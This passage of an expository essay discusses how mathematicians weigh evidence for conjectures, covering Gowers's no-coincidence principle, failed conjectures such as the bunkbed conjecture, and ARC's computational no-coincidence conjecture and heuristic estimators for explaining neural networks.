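But the class we choose depends on what we know. To fourteen decimal places, e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925. Someone who knew nothing special about 163 would give this number almost no chance of being so close to a whole number. After working out the first twelve decimals, all of them 9s, the same person might conclude that it is a whole number. Both judgements would be reasonable but wrong. The number is very slightly less than 640,320³ + 744, where 744 is the constant term in the series for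 the j-function. A number theorist who recognized 163 would have expected the number to be very close to a whole number. Gowers's answer therefore keeps the probabilities but makes them depend on what a person knows, which fits Pólya's reason for not attaching numbers to them.

### Conjectures that failed

In 1919 Pólya had himself asked whether, for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count each time, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, and 1 has none. Up to 10, exactly half have an odd number (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8). When his book came out in 1954, nobody knew that this conjecture was false. C. B. Haselgrove refuted it in 1958. It first fails at n = 906,150,257.

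Most of the more than 900 million successes would have happened anyway, because the lead of the numbers with an odd count hovers around 0.68 × √n, which is about 20,000 when n is 900 million, and only rarely disappears. The checks therefore belonged under Pólya's second pattern. DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, mentions another regularity that holds for a very long time. A standard estimate of the number of primes up to n, the logarithmic integral, is too high for small n, but Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate and the true count overtake each other infinitely often.

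The bunkbed conjecture, which Pieter Kasteleyn proposed in 1985, was supported by an intuitive argument as well as by checks. It concerns a network of points and lines (the lower bunk) with a copy directly above it (the upper bunk), and vertical posts joining some of the points to their copies. Each line in either bunk is deleted with the same fixed probability, but the posts all stay. Kasteleyn conjectured that if u and v are points in the lower bunk, u is at least as likely to remain connected to v as to the copy of v above it. This seems plausible because any path from u to the upper bunk has to include a post.

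*Bunkbed conjecture for complete bipartite graphs and related classes of graphs* (2022) reports a "strong intuition" that the conjecture is true, although mathematicians had proved it only for several families of networks and for all networks with just one or two posts. Olle Häggström had also proved analogous statements about random walks and the Ising model, a simple model of magnets.

Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2024), in *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, refuted the conjecture with a network that has 7,222 points, 14,442 lines and three posts. They started from a counterexample that Lawrence Hollom had found for a version where each link joins three points instead of two. In Hollom's example, which has six links, u is connected to the copy of v with probability 13/64 and to v itself with probability 12/64. They then replaced each link with a piece of ordinary network that behaves in almost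 the same way.

In the final network, the two probabilities differ by less than 10⁻⁴³³¹. Gladkov and colleagues also found a network of only 82 points, where the difference is about 10⁻⁴⁷. Nobody could have noticed either difference by simulating random deletions. The intuition was poor evidence too, because much of it applies equally to similar statements that are false. *The bunkbed conjecture is not robust to generalisation* (2024) shows that the conjecture also fails for networks with one-way lines and for networks that lose points instead of lines.

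### Two surprises in 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition in a list. A typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every choice of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than 0.

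In October 2026 OpenAI refuted this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and William Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the exponent as roughly n log log n/√(log n). Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

Gasarch then published the reasons he had written down two years earlier for believing the hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), he gave two reasons: many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence, and it was his own opinion. He had a better reason for believing P ≠ NP, because a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP. He wished a similar theorem supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but doubted there was one. Two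 similar hypotheses on his list were disproved in the same month, though by small margins. One was that a certain problem about sums needs about n² steps, but Anthropic's method takes about n^1.9992. A fourth belief, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.

Experience with real 3-SAT problems could not have helped, because the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, as Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. But other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) described another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Experts had missed an idea they could simplify quickly once they saw it, so their failure to find a faster method was weaker evidence than it had seemed. Gowers had made a similar point in 2023 about factoring large numbers, a field where very unexpected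 algorithms had already turned up.

The other surprise was about matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two n by n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The answer has n² entries, so the exponent can't be below 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a method with exponent 9/4 in October 2026. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon presented it for human readers. In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, along with a Lean version of the result.

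The best known exponent for matrix multiplication had kept falling for decades, and nobody had found a reason it should stop before reaching 2. But it would also have kept falling if the true value were 9/4. The best lower bounds, such as 2.5n² multiplications, had barely improved, which may have been due more to the difficulty of proving lower bounds than to any fact about matrices.

### The Riemann hypothesis

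Mathematicians were less sure of the Riemann hypothesis than of Goldbach's conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals 0) all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. In 2023 Gowers gave it at least a 90% chance, but stressed that he was not an expert. Andrew Odlyzko, who had computed a great many zeros, would not have been especially surprised by a very large counterexample, because the zeta function settles into its long-run behavior so slowly.

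Computers had checked the zeros up to a height of about 3 × 10¹² along the line. On its own, this is the kind of evidence that misled people about Pólya's conjecture. But Enrico Bombieri pointed to a harder test. There are reasons to expect a counterexample near places where the function is unusually large, and Odlyzko had searched regions where counterexamples were more likely and found none. His checks included 175 million consecutive zeros at heights around 10²⁰.

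Mathematicians had also proved that at least 40% of the zeros lie on the line. It would be odd for a naturally defined set to lie mostly, but not entirely, on a line. The gaps between zeros closely matched predictions from the theory of random matrices, which nobody would have guessed otherwise. Mathematicians had proved several surprising consequences of the hypothesis without assuming it, and had already proved versions of it for other zeta functions.

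Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release.

Analogues of the bunkbed conjecture had been proved too, so analogy didn't set the Riemann hypothesis apart. Unlike the bunkbed conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis had also passed tests that it would probably have failed if it were false. Still, one success doesn't show how reliable such tests are. We also can't work out a failure rate from famous failures, since people remember them for being surprising.

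### Reasons to believe and reasons why

Most of this evidence supports a conjecture without explaining it. Finding trillions of zeros on a line is a good reason to believe that the rest are there too, but it doesn't show why any of them should be. In Aristotle's example, the fact that planets don't twinkle is evidence that they are near, but it isn't why they are near. In Pólya's first two patterns, we reason back from a consequence to the conjecture, whereas an explanation would have to start from something the conjecture depends on.

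DeDeo suggests that the many unexpected consequences of the Riemann hypothesis might be a reason for it to be true, even if it had no reasonably short proof. He compares this to physics, where researchers value a theory that accounts for several apparently unrelated forces. But such a theory explains the forces, not the reverse, so the comparison makes the consequences a reason to believe the hypothesis rather than the reason it is true. A proof may not show why it is true in a usable form either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the computer checks do not explain Alpöge's proof, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

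The random model of the primes is different because it estimates the number of splits from facts about primes. It seems to explain why multiples of 3 tend to split in more ways, without proving that they do. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the model also suggests why, since a large number has so many possible splits that it would be strange for all of them to fail. An externalist can object that the primes are not random, and that whether a particular number splits depends on which smaller numbers are prime. But the part about remainders is a fact about the primes, and the model adds only the assumption that nothing else interferes.

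Gowers credits Don Zagier with the idea that many problems in number theory are hard because we have to prove that something happens exactly as we would expect. If Goldbach's conjecture is one of these problems, nothing about it is striking once we know the model, so on Lange's account it would need a proof but no explanation.

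## Whether every surprising truth has a reason

Gowers could treat the failure of Goldbach's conjecture as a kind of miracle only because he assumes that miracles in mathematics don't happen without a reason. He states this assumption in two forms. His no-coincidence principle is that if "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it. His no-miracle principle extends this to surprising facts that have no natural probability. He uses "reason" to mean an argument, which need not be a proof.

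P = NP would be a miracle of the second kind. Gowers asks his readers to find the two prime factors of 35,873,023. Anyone can check in a minute that 5,347 × 6,709 gives this number, but knowing how to multiply doesn't help us find the factors. If P = NP, there would be a quick way to find an answer whenever there is a quick way to check one. It is hard to say how improbable that is, but it would certainly need explaining.

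Given the two principles, Gowers can read "probably true" as a judgment about which reasons exist. If miracles never happen without a reason, and few miracles of a certain kind have a reason, then few of them happen.

Gowers thinks that experience amply supports the no-coincidence principle, but the record is biased because mathematicians publish the reasons they find for coincidences and usually forget the coincidences they don't explain. An unexplained coincidence also can't refute the principle, since somebody may explain it later.

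### The digits of π

A number is normal if every block of digits occurs in it as often as it would in a random sequence. Each digit takes up a tenth of the places, each pair a hundredth, and so on. Mathematicians widely believe that π is normal. As of 2023, nobody had proved this, or even ruled out that all the digits of π are 0s and 1s from some point on.

Gowers defends the belief that π is normal by arguing that if it were not, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and that almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that shows up clearly within the first million digits. For example, if 11% of the digits were 3s, the first million would contain about 110,000 of them, while a random sequence would contain 100,000, give or take a few hundred. The actual number is 100,229.

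When Gowers wrote, computers had calculated 62.8 trillion digits of π, with no sign of a pattern. A bias could still begin later, but he finds it very hard to imagine a proof that one does. Decimal digits depend on the number ten, which seems to have nothing to do with π.

The no-coincidence principle differs from the assumption that patterns continue, a distinction made in a reply in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*. If 11% of the first million digits had been 3s, ordinary induction would lead us to expect the same of the next million. From the no-coincidence principle, we could conclude only that the pattern had a reason, and that reason might imply that the pattern stops.

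### A pattern that stops for a reason

This happens with e^(π√163), whose decimals start with exactly twelve 9s. If its fractional part were random, the chance that it would be this close to a whole number would be about 1.5 in a trillion.

The reason comes from the j-function, whose coefficients also led to moonshine:

j = 1/q + 744 + 196,884q + …

When q is −1/e^(π√163), number theory shows that j is exactly −640,320³. Substituting these values and rearranging gives

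e^(π√163) = 640,320³ + 744 − 196,884/e^(π√163) + …

and the remaining terms are far smaller still. The value of j is a whole number because of a special property of 163. If we extend the fractions by including √−163, the whole numbers of the new system still factor into primes in only one way. The largest prime with this property is 163, but 43 and 67 have it too, and the same formula applies to them.

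| Number | Nearest whole number | How far below it |
|---|---|---|
| e^(π√43) | 960³ + 744 | 0.00022 |
| e^(π√67) | 5,280³ + 744 | 0.0000013 |
| e^(π√163) | 640,320³ + 744 | 0.00000000000075 |

Each gap is 196,884 divided by the number itself. So the same reason explains why these numbers are so close to whole numbers but not equal to them, and how far off they are.

Another of Gowers's examples is that (1 + √2)³⁰ is within about three trillionths of a whole number. If we multiply out (1 + √2)³⁰ and (1 − √2)³⁰ and add the results, every term with √2 in it cancels, so the sum is a whole number. Since 1 − √2 is about −0.41, its 30th power is tiny, so (1 + √2)³⁰ is very close to that whole number.

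A reason can also account for only part of a coincidence. The number e^π − π is about 19.9991, and for a long time its closeness to 20 seemed to have no explanation. But a certain infinite sum equals exactly 1, and its first term is (8π − 2)/e^π. The other terms add up to only about 0.0003, so e^π is close to 8π − 2, and e^π − π is close to 7π − 2. Since π is close to 22/7, 7π − 2 is close to 20. This explains why e^π − π is within about 0.01 of 20, but it is actually ten times closer than that, and the extra closeness seems to be luck.

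### Natural statements

The six digits of π starting at the 20th decimal place are 626433. The chance of getting exactly these digits was one in a million, but nobody is amazed by them, though we would have been amazed by 000000. Gowers therefore defines a miracle, roughly, as something that we would have thought very unlikely beforehand and that has a very simple description.

This leaves borderline cases. Gowers learned only after writing his definition that π has six 9s in a row within its first 800 digits. The chance that some digit would appear six times in a row that early is a little under 1%. He found this surprising, but not surprising enough to need an explanation.

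The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why simplicity matters when we generalize from examples. Something is "grue" if it is green until 2050 and blue from then on. All the emeralds we have seen are grue as well as green, but we don't expect emeralds to turn blue. Gowers gives a mathematical version, the conjecture that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes except the powers of 2^1,000,000,000. The even numbers checked so far fit this as well as they fit Goldbach's conjecture, because nobody has checked numbers that large.

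Gowers replies that this altered conjecture could be false without any miracle. It would be false if the primes behaved as usual, because 2^1,000,000,000 would then be a sum of two primes in a great many ways. He also suggests that, roughly speaking, a statement is more natural the less it depends on particular constants, and 2^1,000,000,000 is a very arbitrary constant.

What seems natural can change as we learn more. Suppose each pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same place inside the circle. With one to five points, the lines divide the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Doubling seems natural until we count the regions for six points, which give 31 rather than 32, and for seven, which give 57.

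The number of regions can't keep doubling. Each region has a corner at one of the points or at a crossing, and counting these corners shows that n points give at most n⁴ regions, which doubling would eventually exceed. The correct formula counts the ways to choose at most four of n − 1 things. When n is 5 or less, n − 1 is at most four, so the formula counts all 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible choices. The early doubling therefore had a reason, and as with e^(π√163), the reason also explains why the pattern stops.

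The restriction to natural statements makes the principle more plausible but harder to test. If a coincidence seems to have no reason, a defender of the principle can always say that the coincidence was not outrageous enough or the statement not natural enough.

### True just because

The mathematician Philip Davis defended a similar principle in 1981, that a coincidence is strong evidence that some theory covers all its parts. In *Mathematics, Religion, and Contingent Beauty*, Zeilberger (2008) compares this kind of belief to religious faith. He agrees that it has led to deep mathematics and that moonshine has a reason, but he thinks beautiful facts that are true "Just Because" are as common as those with a reason.

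Some of his examples are not very surprising. If 25 people are at a party and any two of them either love or hate each other, then there are five who all love each other or four who all hate each other, and 25 is the smallest number that guarantees this. But some number had to be the smallest, and 25 is no more remarkable than 24 or 26.

The first Rogers–Ramanujan identity is a better example. It concerns two ways of writing a number as a sum:

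- **Spaced parts.** Any two parts must differ by at least 2. For 9 there are five such sums: 9, 8 + 1, 7 + 2, 6 + 3 and 5 + 3 + 1.
- **Parts from a list.** Every part must leave a remainder of 1 or 4 when divided by 5, so the parts can be 1, 4, 6, 9 and so on. For 9 there are again five sums: 9, 6 + 1 + 1 + 1, 4 + 4 + 1, 4 with five 1s, and nine 1s.

The two counts agree for every whole number. Mathematicians have proved this in several ways, but Zeilberger quotes G. H. Hardy's complaint that the proofs are "essentially verification".

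Zeilberger's other main example is about walks on a grid. We start in the corner of a quarter-plane and move one step at a time to the left, to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and left. We must stay in the quarter-plane and end in the corner. There are 2 such walks with two steps, 11 with four and 85 with six. Ira Gessel conjectured a simple formula, in which we get the count for 2n steps by multiplying the previous count by

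4(6n − 1)(2n − 1) / ((n + 1)(3n + 2)).

Similar kinds of walk usually have much more complicated counts. Zeilberger, Manuel Kauers and Christoph Koutschan proved the formula using a fast computer, and Zeilberger called the proof so ugly that it was beautiful. He offered 100 dollars for a short proof that didn't use a computer, and hoped nobody would find one.

Others have since found proofs that people can follow. Zeilberger had said that Mireille Bousquet-Mélou could not find one, but she did in 2016. He had also said that losing his money would show only that he had chosen a bad example, so his view is as hard to refute as Gowers's.

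These examples also show that "reason" is ambiguous. If any proof counts as a reason, every proved coincidence has one, and Zeilberger's computer proof was enough to satisfy the principle. The principle is much stronger if a reason has to show why the formula is so simple, which that proof did not do. Gowers doesn't require a reason to be rigorous, and he doesn't say how much it has to explain.

Other supposed counterexamples are weaker. In a short piece published by Edge, the physicist and mathematician Freeman Dyson says he believes that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. For example, 131072 becomes 270131, which is not a power of five. Only three or four powers of two have any given number of digits, and at most two powers of five do, so a match becomes less likely as the numbers get longer. If the digits were random, the chance of any match above a billion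 would be less than one in a billion, and the smaller cases are easy to check.

Dyson concludes that the statement is true only because the odds are in its favor, and is therefore unprovable. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the digits of powers of two aren't really random and a proof might use some pattern in them that nobody has noticed. Dyson points out that the same statement about powers of three is easy to prove, because reversing a number's digits doesn't change whether 3 divides it, and 3 never divides a power of two.

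Gregory Chaitin's examples of truths without a reason are the binary digits of the probability that a randomly chosen computer program eventually stops. He proved that any fixed system of axioms can settle only finitely many of them. But these digits look just like the results of coin tosses, so no single digit is surprising. Baker's accidental truths, which lack a unified proof, need not be surprising either.

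Gowers can accept all of this, because he claims only that truths we had good grounds not to expect have a reason. Dyson's argument depends on the same idea, since he assumes that the digits behave as if they were random unless something makes them behave differently.

### A conjecture about circuits

Mathematicians can't prove or refute the principle while "outrageous" and "reason" remain undefined. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has tried to turn it into an exact statement. Eric Neyman presented ARC's version in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

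The statement is about circuits, which pass a fixed number of bits (0s and 1s) through a series of gates. Each gate performs a simple operation on a few bits. In a reversible circuit, no gate turns two different inputs into the same output, so the whole circuit only rearranges the possible strings of bits. ARC considers the following property of reversible circuits on 3n bits.

**Property P.** No input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

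When n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit rearranged the strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such inputs, and the chance of getting none is about e^(−1,024), or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones. ARC proposes that every circuit with property P has some structure responsible for it, and that a short message, called an advice string, can point this structure out. A program called a verifier decides whether to accept the advice string.

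**Computational no-coincidence conjecture.** There is a polynomial-time verifier that reads a reversible circuit and an advice string, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, it accepts some advice string of polynomial length;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, it accepts no such string.

"Polynomial" means that the verifier's running time and the length of the string grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. ARC suggests making a random circuit from n² layers of n gates. Each gate rearranges the eight possible values of three bits in one of 40,320 ways.

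A claim about one particular circuit of this kind is not natural in Gowers's sense, because stating it requires listing thousands of arbitrary gates. ARC makes up for this by choosing an extraordinarily improbable property. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, explains the idea with a smaller example. Ten bits can describe about 1,000 different possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen, and we shouldn't look for a reason. But if something happens that was too unlikely to expect even once among those possibilities, it needs a reason.

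For circuits, this argument works only when n is large enough. When n is 10, there are so many circuits that some would have property P by chance even if they all behaved like random rearrangements. When n is 20, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ circuits of the suggested kind, and the chance of property P is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰, so we would expect no circuit to have the property by chance.

A commenter on the post objected that most truths have no explanation shorter than checking them directly. For example, a simple program may stop after exactly 100 steps for no particular reason. Hilton's example answers this, since there are many simple programs and some had to stop after about that many steps. The commenter also argued that any system of heuristic arguments, like any system of proofs, must miss some truths, and that a few of these will look like coincidences. ARC has not proved that this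 can't happen with property P.

### Versions that failed

ARC first considered ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and counted it as a coincidence if the output was always 1. This was a poor choice because many random circuits of this kind give the same output whatever the input, so the property isn't surprising. Also, even with a better choice of random circuits, a verifier could ignore the advice string, try a few inputs, and accept if the output was 1 every time.

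The next version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property was that no input produces an output of all zeros. Trying a few inputs is no longer enough, because such an output may be too rare to find that way. But these random circuits still don't behave like random functions, so ARC uses random reversible circuits, which seem to.

ARC also tried an easier problem about networks of points. The network has three groups of n points, and we join each pair of points from different groups with probability about 1/√n. If n is 10,000, we expect about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. A network with far more than ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. Here ARC could prove that a fast verifier and short advice strings exist, but decided we couldn't learn much about the general principle from such a simple problem.

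### Why 99% and not 100%

If a circuit doesn't have property P, one input is enough to prove it, and anyone can check that input by running the circuit once. Problems where a short certificate can prove the answer "no" belong to the class coNP, and those where one can prove the answer "yes" belong to NP. Most complexity theorists, including those at ARC, believe that NP and coNP are different, which would mean that some problems in coNP have no short certificates for "yes".

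Suppose we changed 99% to 100% in the conjecture, counting only circuits without property P. The verifier would then accept some advice string exactly when the circuit has the property, so that string would be a short certificate of the property. This would imply NP = coNP, because recognizing property P is as hard as any problem in coNP.

To see why it is so hard, take any circuit D that reads n bits and outputs one. From D we can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves x and y alone, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. Now let z consist of zeros. If some x makes D output 1, the zeros stay as they are, and property P fails. If no x does, z always turns into ones, and property P holds. So the new circuit has property P exactly when D is unsatisfiable, meaning that it never outputs 1, and recognizing unsatisfiable circuits is one of the hardest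 problems in coNP. (ARC's post has "satisfiable" here, but this is a slip.)

ARC thinks that 99% is much easier than 100%, because almost all random objects look random in every obvious way. For example, in a very long random string of bits, the proportion of zeros is almost certainly between 49.9% and 50.1%. The verifier can therefore accept any circuit with an odd feature, such as too many gates of one type, without determining whether it has property P.

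But ARC has little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments, randomly chosen small circuits with property P always had very obvious structure. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that larger circuits have structure that a short string can describe. According to the discussion under the post, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

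The conjecture may be hard to settle either way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the normality of π as another example of how hard it is to prove a lack of structure. Refuting the conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP.

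*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (De Bona, 2025) shows how giving the verifier a second test could raise the figure of 99%. A standard translation turns the question "Did the verifier accept this circuit by mistake?" into a new circuit, which has property P exactly when the answer is no. A circuit that has property P passes both tests. If a fixed share of the mistakenly accepted circuits fail the second test, repeating the process makes mistakes as rare as we like. With a share of 10%, for example, 22 rounds reduce the mistakes from 1% to below 0.1%.

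De Bona has to assume that such a fixed share exists. The verifier may also become much slower with each round, so the process never reaches 100% and doesn't prove that NP = coNP. De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

The fast algorithms for 3-SAT don't settle the question either. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and the OpenAI paper that Computational Complexity describes both give methods that count the solutions, so a run of either method can prove that there are none. But the known upper bounds on their running time are far above polynomial, so a record of the run could be much too long for an advice string. The methods may not save time for ARC's circuits either. A random circuit has n³ gates, and translating it into 3-SAT takes at least one variable for each gate, so the guaranteed time is 2 to a power only slightly below n³, whereas trying every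 input that ends in n zeros takes 2²ⁿ runs of the circuit.

### Random neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) replace the circuits with neural networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. For this to work, the network's outputs for different inputs must be almost unrelated, as they are for random reversible circuits.

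Whether the outputs are unrelated depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that the network applies to its sums. Using an approximation for very wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson show that the outputs become unrelated exactly when this function averages 0 over normally distributed numbers. ReLU is never negative, so its average is above 0. Shifting ReLU down by about 0.4 brings its average to 0, and the S-shaped function tanh already averages 0. According to their formulas, three layers with ReLU raise a correlation of 0.5 between two inputs to about 0.74, while three layers with the shifted ReLU lower it to about 0.29.

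Their version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs. The property is that no choice of inputs makes all n outputs negative. As stated, though, this property is not rare. Each of the 2ⁿ choices of inputs has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making all the outputs negative, so we expect about one choice to do so. If the outputs behave as if random, the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. No verifier could accept a string for that 37% of random networks and also accept none for 99% of random networks.

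This looks like an easily repaired mistake in the choice of property. If we required that half of the outputs are never all negative, we would expect 2^(n/2) exceptions, and a network with none would again be an outrageous coincidence. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### Reasons that leave something to luck

If ARC's conjecture is true, a verifier can use a short advice string to distinguish any circuit with property P from almost all random circuits. The verifier may also accept strings for circuits without the property, so an accepted string does not prove that a circuit has it. ARC hopes to find a verifier whose strings describe the circuit's structure, but says that the strings might not do so in any natural sense.

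Even a string that describes the structure may explain only part of the coincidence. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n as if at random. Among inputs that end in n zeros, only the middle n bits now matter, which leaves 2ⁿ cases, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of violating property P. About 37% of such circuits will therefore have the property. The verifier has to accept a string for each circuit that does, and an obvious choice is one that identifies the untouched bits. For n = 10, knowing about those bits raises the chance of property P from e^(−1,024) to 37%, but it doesn't explain why this circuit has the property and another like it does not. As with e^π − π, the reason makes the coincidence much less surprising, though it is still partly due to chance.

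If the conjecture is false, then any verifier that accepts few enough random circuits misses some circuits with property P. Dunbar and Aaronson would take this as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect to find them inside AI models. That conclusion seems too strong, because a few exceptions for each verifier would make the conjecture false, and training might never produce anything like them.

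Gowers's principle could also still hold, since it covers only natural statements and doesn't require reasons to be short. ARC has more at stake, because it is looking for explanations of neural networks that a computer can use. Neyman writes that if the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that networks can be explained in its sense and change its research direction.

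## The case for explaining a network without proving anything about it

A network with random weights almost never does anything useful, so when a trained network makes few mistakes, ARC regards this as a surprising mathematical fact and expects it to have a reason. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives an example in *Returning to ARC*. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 solves a large share of math problems generated at random from a simple distribution. Its weights determine that share, but nobody can work it out from the weights, so we have to run the model and count. Christiano argues that in mathematics and physics, people have nearly always eventually explained the surprising results of computations. He thinks a neural network is the same sort of thing, only far more complicated.

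The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubts that an explanation of a network's behavior could be a proof. In a 2024 post, ARC points out that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that don't matter to the behavior in question. It has to cover the worst case for each of them, so it guarantees much less than the network achieves. For example, in some image-recognition networks, a neuron that responds to curves feeds a later neuron that also responds to them. The weights between the two seem to explain what the later neuron does. To prove it, we would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. ARC thinks we can reasonably assume that none does until somebody finds one.

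A heuristic argument relies on this kind of assumption throughout. Its conclusion is a best guess based on the structure people have pointed out, assuming there is no more.

### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the main assumption behind such arguments. If we know the averages of X and Y but nothing about how the two variables are related, we estimate the average of XY by multiplying the two averages. Likewise, we estimate the chance that two events both happen by multiplying their probabilities.

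Take twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so we estimate that x and x + 2 are both prime with probability 1/(ln N)². This gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. We can then improve the estimate by noticing how the two events are related. Most importantly, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

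The count for a short range of numbers can differ from the estimate by chance. Missing a connection is a more serious danger. The same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Heuristic arguments are defeasible: further considerations can overturn them even if every step so far was sound. The probabilities they yield account only for chance, not for the possibility of such a reversal.

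The equation a³ + b³ = c³ shows how subtle the missing consideration can be. If we treat the cubes as scattered independently, we expect the equation to have infinitely many solutions, though very few small ones. But a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues think reversals like this are unusual. Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ had no solutions, while the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong.

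Christiano and colleagues want to make such reasoning precise with what they call a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and returns an estimate of its value. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a complete proof, an estimator can always return a best guess. *Research update* illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and one showing that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After twenty such arguments, the estimate is exact.

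The estimates should also be consistent with each other. The estimate for X + Y should be the sum of the estimates for X and Y. If the program receives a proof that X is at least 0, its estimate for X should not be negative, whatever other arguments it receives. Repeating an argument should not change the estimate. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that an estimate will be 3 too low, it should already have added 3 to that estimate.

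### An estimate for a small network

The network f(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) is simple enough for us to compare a heuristic argument with a proof.

**Claim B.** If x and y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the mean output of f is 2/3.

The mean of y is 0.5, so we only need the mean of ReLU(x − y). The difference x − y has mean 0. Since x and y are independent and each have variance 1/12, its variance is 1/6. Suppose we know nothing else about the difference and treat it as Gaussian. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v, the mean of ReLU is √(v/(2π)), which is about 0.163 here. The estimate is therefore 0.5 + 0.163 = 0.663.

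Here we can also do the calculation exactly. The difference x − y follows a triangular distribution, so the mean of ReLU(x − y) is the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. This proves Claim B and shows that the estimate was too low by about 0.004. We would need to run f on about 3,850 random inputs to expect an error that small. We can improve the estimate without working out the whole distribution by including the fourth cumulant, which roughly describes how a distribution's tails differ from those of a bell curve. This raises the estimate to 0.6669.

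Now suppose we know only that x and y are each uniform. We then presume that they are independent, but we may have to give up that presumption. If we learn that x always equals y, the difference has variance 0 and the estimate falls to 0.5, which is correct. The table shows the Gaussian estimate for this and other possible relationships between x and y.

| Relation between x and y | Variance of x − y | Estimate | True mean |
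|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/6 | 0.663 | 0.667 |
| y = x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y = 1 − x | 1/3 | 0.730 | 0.75 |
| y = x a third of the time, at random, and otherwise 1 − x | 2/9 | 0.688 | 0.667 |

In the last row, someone who wrongly presumed independence would have estimated 0.663, and learning the correct variance would make that estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen sometimes with any estimator, however good. Someone can therefore make an estimate worse on purpose by choosing which true facts to give the estimator.

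### Counting surprise

ARC also wants to measure how much a heuristic argument explains. Its method, surprise accounting, asks how surprising a fact remains once we have the explanation, and charges for the explanation itself:

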